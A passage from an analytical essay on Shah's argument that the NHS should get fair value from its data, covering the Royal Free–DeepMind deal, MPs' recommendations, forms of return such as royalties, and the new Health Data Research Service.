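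Barbara Prainsack raises difficulties with such schemes in *Logged out* (2019), a peer-reviewed article in *Big Data & Society*. Much thinking about commons comes from studies of pastures and fisheries, where too many users can ruin the resource. Data can be in more than one place at once, so rules made for physical resources do not transfer easily. In *Jumping to exclusions* (2019), a summary of the article, Prainsack argues against opening a data commons to everyone, because people who are already powerful can make the best use of an open resource. If anyone could use Maya's old runs, an insurer with a large team of analysts would probably learn more from them than a patients' group would.

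Shah's requirement that researchers be certified fits this argument well, because certification keeps people out. But Prainsack also asks who may contribute data, who benefits from it and who takes part in governing it. Shah's corporation could exclude the insurer without giving Maya a say in which researchers it admitted.

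## Shah's case for public value from NHS data

Shah also argued that the public should get more from the data that public bodies already hold, above all the NHS. He made this argument in his 2017 column on DeepMind, in evidence to MPs that November and in remarks in May 2018. His 2018 proposals deal with company data that could serve the public, whereas this argument deals with what companies should give in return for access to data held by public bodies.

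### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs three London hospitals, agreed to give DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company owned by Google, access to the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was to build an app to alert doctors to acute kidney injury. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, the trust received no money. Bradley, Hemphill and colleagues (2022) write in *Healthcare systems must get fair value for their data* that the trust hoped instead for bespoke software, "reputational gain" and a place at the forefront of a promising technology.

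In July 2017, the Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had shared the data without an appropriate legal basis. She only asked the trust to improve its processes, and did not fine it or make it take the data back. Shah doubted that such a mild response would deter worse misuse.

Shah drew three lessons in his column. The first was to be open about what data changes hands, since the public had learned the extent of the transfer from journalists. Under open contracting, people could have asked whether a Google company was the best choice to make "a relatively simple app". The second was to share no more data than the task requires. An alert app may have to cover everyone in hospital, because nobody knows who will develop the condition, but Shah could not see why it needed five years of identifiable records on every patient. The third was to strengthen governance. Shah found it shocking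 that the trust had not assessed the effect on privacy before giving access. He gave DeepMind some credit for setting up an independent review panel, though late, with its own budget and no gagging clauses.

None of these lessons is about price. Even if DeepMind had paid millions, patients would not have known about the transfer, and the app would have needed no more of their records. The case supports Shah's column well, but it is weaker support for the argument about bargaining he later built on it.

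### Who needs whom?

Shah set out that argument to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in November 2017. He said the Royal Free had been "seduced by the magic of the algorithm company" and had not realised that it held the more important asset. More and more companies would offer algorithms, while the public sector had "the magic dataset, on which they have a monopoly". He argued that public bodies should therefore negotiate with more confidence, refuse exclusive contracts and insist on transparency from suppliers, but he did not call for payment. He extended the point to the records of the tax and benefits departments.

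UKAuthority, a public-sector technology news service, quoted Shah as saying that the public sector "has the power in these negotiations". The official transcript has the more cautious "some power". By May 2018 Shah was putting it more strongly himself, warning in the Royal Statistical Society's *New recommendations for utilising public sector data* that the public sector could be "taken for a ride" and that "the power lies in the data not in the algorithm".

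The society also credits Shah with the line "algorithms are valueless without data", but the committee's report attributes it to Dominic King, a research scientist at DeepMind Health. The line is more persuasive coming from King, because he worked for the company that needed the data.

Other witnesses broadly agreed with Shah. Nick Jennings, a professor of artificial intelligence at Imperial College London, told the committee that the algorithms were "not the clever part". Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute said that big companies can publish their source code without losing their power, because that power comes from their data.

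Even if algorithms are worthless without data, a hospital gets little value from data it has nobody to analyse. The hospital or company with more alternatives usually gets the better terms. Shah saw this, which is why he stressed that algorithm companies would multiply. He probably overstated the NHS's monopoly, though. The NHS consists of many organisations that can make separate deals, so a company that one hospital refuses can try another or go abroad. Bradley and colleagues describe how Ascension, an American hospital chain, gave Google detailed data on millions of patients.

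King told the committee that NHS data was so disconnected and uncleaned that it took many months to get it ready for DeepMind's work on kidney disease. A hospital that cannot do this work itself has to let the company do it, and will find it harder to demand a high price for its data.

In the same hearing, Louise Amoore, a geographer at Durham University, cautioned MPs against thinking of data and algorithms as entirely separate, because developers keep adjusting an algorithm as it processes new data. A company can therefore keep much of a dataset's value in an improved algorithm, even if it returns every record. So the hospital has the most bargaining power before the company has learned from the data, and the contract has to settle who will own the results.

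Shah could also have noted that in its deal with DeepMind, the Royal Free had been dazzled by an algorithm company whose app simply applied an existing NHS algorithm, according to Bradley and colleagues.

### What MPs recommended

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee largely adopted Shah's view in its report of May 2018. It wanted the government to negotiate for better services and more transparency, and "not simply accept what the developers offer in return for data access". It recommended that the Crown Commercial Service, the government's purchasing agency, commission a review to design a standard way of buying algorithms developed with private partners. It also suggested that data trusts could become a forum for such deals. The committee called these steps urgent because public bodies were already signing agreements without comprehensive national guidance.

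The government replied in September. Computer Weekly's *Government positive to Science and Technology Committee's report on algorithms* (2018) called the response "overwhelmingly positive", whereas The Register's *MPs' proposal to cash in on public-private algos given a solid 'maybe'* (2018) called it "mealy-mouthed". The Register's description seems fairer. The government promised only that the purchasing agency would "explore the points raised by the committee". It favoured data trusts, but The Register expected these to be a framework for writing agreements, not organisations that hold data like Shah's proposed charitable corporation. UKAuthority's *Government swerves MPs call for algorithm list* reports that ministers neither accepted nor rejected the committee's request for a public list of the important algorithms in central government.

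Ministers were more definite about the NHS, and had announced plans the week before to ensure that private firms "fairly rewarded" it for data.

### What a fair reward could be

Bradley and colleagues, adapting earlier work by Ghafur and others, compare the main forms that a return to the health service can take.

| The NHS receives | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| a fee | the company pays once for access | the fee may be small compared with what the company later earns, and may deter small firms |
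| a royalty or share of revenue | the NHS gets part of the sales of any resulting product | the NHS owns none of the product |
| a share of profit | the NHS gets part of what remains after costs | the NHS gets nothing if there is no profit |
| shares in the company | the NHS gains if the company grows | established companies dislike the idea |
| part-ownership of the invention | the NHS and the company share the intellectual property | the arrangement is expensive and complicated |
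| a free or cheaper product | the hospital or the whole NHS pays less | other hospitals may have to pay in full, and the NHS earns nothing from sales abroad |

A share of revenue can bring the NHS much more than the same share of profit. Suppose a company sells £10 million worth of scanning software that cost £9.5 million to develop and market. The NHS would receive £500,000 from a 5 per cent share of revenue, but £25,000 from the same share of profit.

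Hospitals have tried several of these arrangements. Oxford University Hospitals took shares and royalties from the company Sensyne Health. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London got access to a DeepMind system that uses eye scans to predict which patients will develop a more serious form of macular degeneration. Neither side has disclosed whether Moorfields' access will expire, or what other NHS hospitals would have to pay.

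Bradley and colleagues think better care is not the only return that matters, though some would say it is. They argue that taxpayers should not pay once to develop a technology and again to use it, and that a health service that bears the costs of failed projects should share in the gains from successful ones. They would ask for less where a company has created a product independently and the NHS has only tested it. This seems reasonable, but someone must judge how much the data contributed, and Amoore's point suggests that this will often be hard.

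### Is the data worth £5 billion?

Bradley and colleagues cite an estimate that the data held by the NHS in England has an "indicative market value" of £5 billion if sold commercially. They do not explain the calculation or make clear whether the figure is a single price or a yearly income. As a single price, it comes to about £90 for each person in England and would cover less than two weeks of the health service's spending.

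The main problem is that the figure assumes a sale. The NHS can let many companies use the same data, so its income depends on how many will pay and how often. A buyer would pay most for data that competitors could not get, but Shah had told MPs that public bodies should avoid exclusive contracts. A market price also leaves out the NHS's costs in preparing the data and the benefits that no company can charge for. The figure gives some reason to think the data is valuable, but a minister should not put it in a budget.

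### The case against charging

Charging for data could slow research. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) records Lord Patel, a doctor and crossbench peer, complaining that even NHS researchers face huge costs to use some health data. High fees would also favour the largest companies, which is a problem for anyone worried about Google. Slow access is another obstacle. Melanie Ivarsson, who runs the new national data service described below, told the peers that many small companies had not even tried to use British data because access took so long, and often bought data in other countries instead. Such companies might rather pay for quick access than wait years for free access.

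The NHS could also lose people's trust by selling access. Bradley and colleagues find broad public support in polls and interviews for sharing patient data with companies, but only where the public clearly benefits and private interests do not gain disproportionately. Ivarsson similarly reported that people consulted by her own organisation were largely comfortable with commercial use if some of the value went back into the health system. Only about 3 to 5 per cent of people currently opt out of having their data used, though many of the rest may not know that they can. Genomics England, which asks rare-disease and cancer patients for consent directly, gets it from more than 90 per cent of them, but these patients have an unusually strong reason to want research.

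A different objection is that health data is better treated as infrastructure, like a road, which a government provides because of everything that people can do with it. Shah's own complaint about technology companies lends some support to this view. If it is wasteful for a company to shut others out of data that many could use at once, it is also wasteful for the NHS to do so by charging a high price. Ivarsson gave the example of research that delayed the onset of dementia, which could save the NHS a great deal of money even if the researchers had paid nothing for the data. The campaign group medConfidential is sceptical for more practical reasons. Its *Clinical Trials* (2026) maintains that "business models for data" have failed for a decade.

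But roads have to be paid for, and the cost of cleaning and protecting health data would otherwise come out of money for patients. A share of revenue deals with these objections better than a fee, because researchers would owe nothing until they had a product to sell. Arranging this would not be simple, because many hospitals lack specialists in commercial and intellectual property law, as Bradley and colleagues point out. They suggest giving hospitals incentives to use central experts, or perhaps requiring them to.

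### The Health Data Research Service

Britain is now building a central body of this kind. The prime minister announced plans for a Health Data Research Service (HDRS) in April 2025, Merron (2025) told Parliament in *Health Data Research Service*. The state and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, are to invest up to £600 million in it. The service will give approved researchers, including companies, a single point of access to health data. The UK government set December 2026 as the start date in a press release, and full operation is due by 2030.

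Digital Health News' *UK should make money from NHS patient data, says health minister* (2025) quotes an interview in which Zubir Ahmed, then the responsible minister, said that Britain should use the service "for the benefit of the Treasury coffers, and patients and citizens". Shah had urged public bodies to be more confident about the value of their data, and Ahmed was. But he included the Treasury among the beneficiaries, whereas people had told Ivarsson's organisation that they wanted value to return to the health system. Ahmed has since resigned. His successor in the innovation brief, James Frith, called health data a "renewable" resource in December 2026 and spoke about medical breakthroughs, not income.

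The service's plans are more modest than Ahmed's remark suggests. Ivarsson told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the service would charge enough to cover the full cost of its work and aimed to support itself. Charging at cost would bring in no surplus for the Treasury or hospitals. The service could still earn more through royalties or a share in inventions, but in June 2026 it had not decided whether to seek them. Its board will decide with the agreement of the health department and the Treasury. The pressure to earn may grow, because the service has funding for only five years, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

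The service should avoid the worst feature of the Royal Free deal. Ivarsson said companies would be able to train AI systems on the data only inside a secure computer system, where everything they did would be logged and anything they took out would be checked. The NHS would keep the data, and therefore much of its bargaining power. But a company could still leave with a valuable trained model, so the undecided question of intellectual property is important.

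The first results will be scientific rather than financial. HDRS announced £7.2 million for eleven projects in *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026). One will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' other records to find out who is most at risk of heart disease. Another will combine tissue from 1,500 bowel cancer cases with clinical and genetic information.

The main gap in Shah's picture of a public sector with a monopoly is that hospitals still negotiate for themselves. In mid-2025 a group of NHS trusts in northern England found no published guidance on how to cost the work involved in a company's request for data, seven years after MPs had urgently called for national guidance, so they wrote their own. Olajide, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial principles for data-enabled research and innovation partnerships in the NHS*, warn that without such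 guidance trusts could undervalue their data and weaken their collective position by each taking a different approach.

Family doctors' records are among the most useful to researchers, but they are also the most divided. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) describes how each general practice legally controls its own patients' records. Several witnesses to the Lords inquiry wanted HDRS to take over that role from about 6,000 practices. Ali, who is training as a GP, worries that control would shift from clinicians to politicians. Nicola Blackwood, who chairs HDRS, told the peers that the public was rightly uncomfortable with one organisation controlling a single store of data.

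A single controller could negotiate better terms than 6,000 practices. But patients who trust their own doctor may not trust a government company that sells access to their data, and they can opt out. If many did, the data would no longer cover nearly everyone, and that coverage is a large part of its value.
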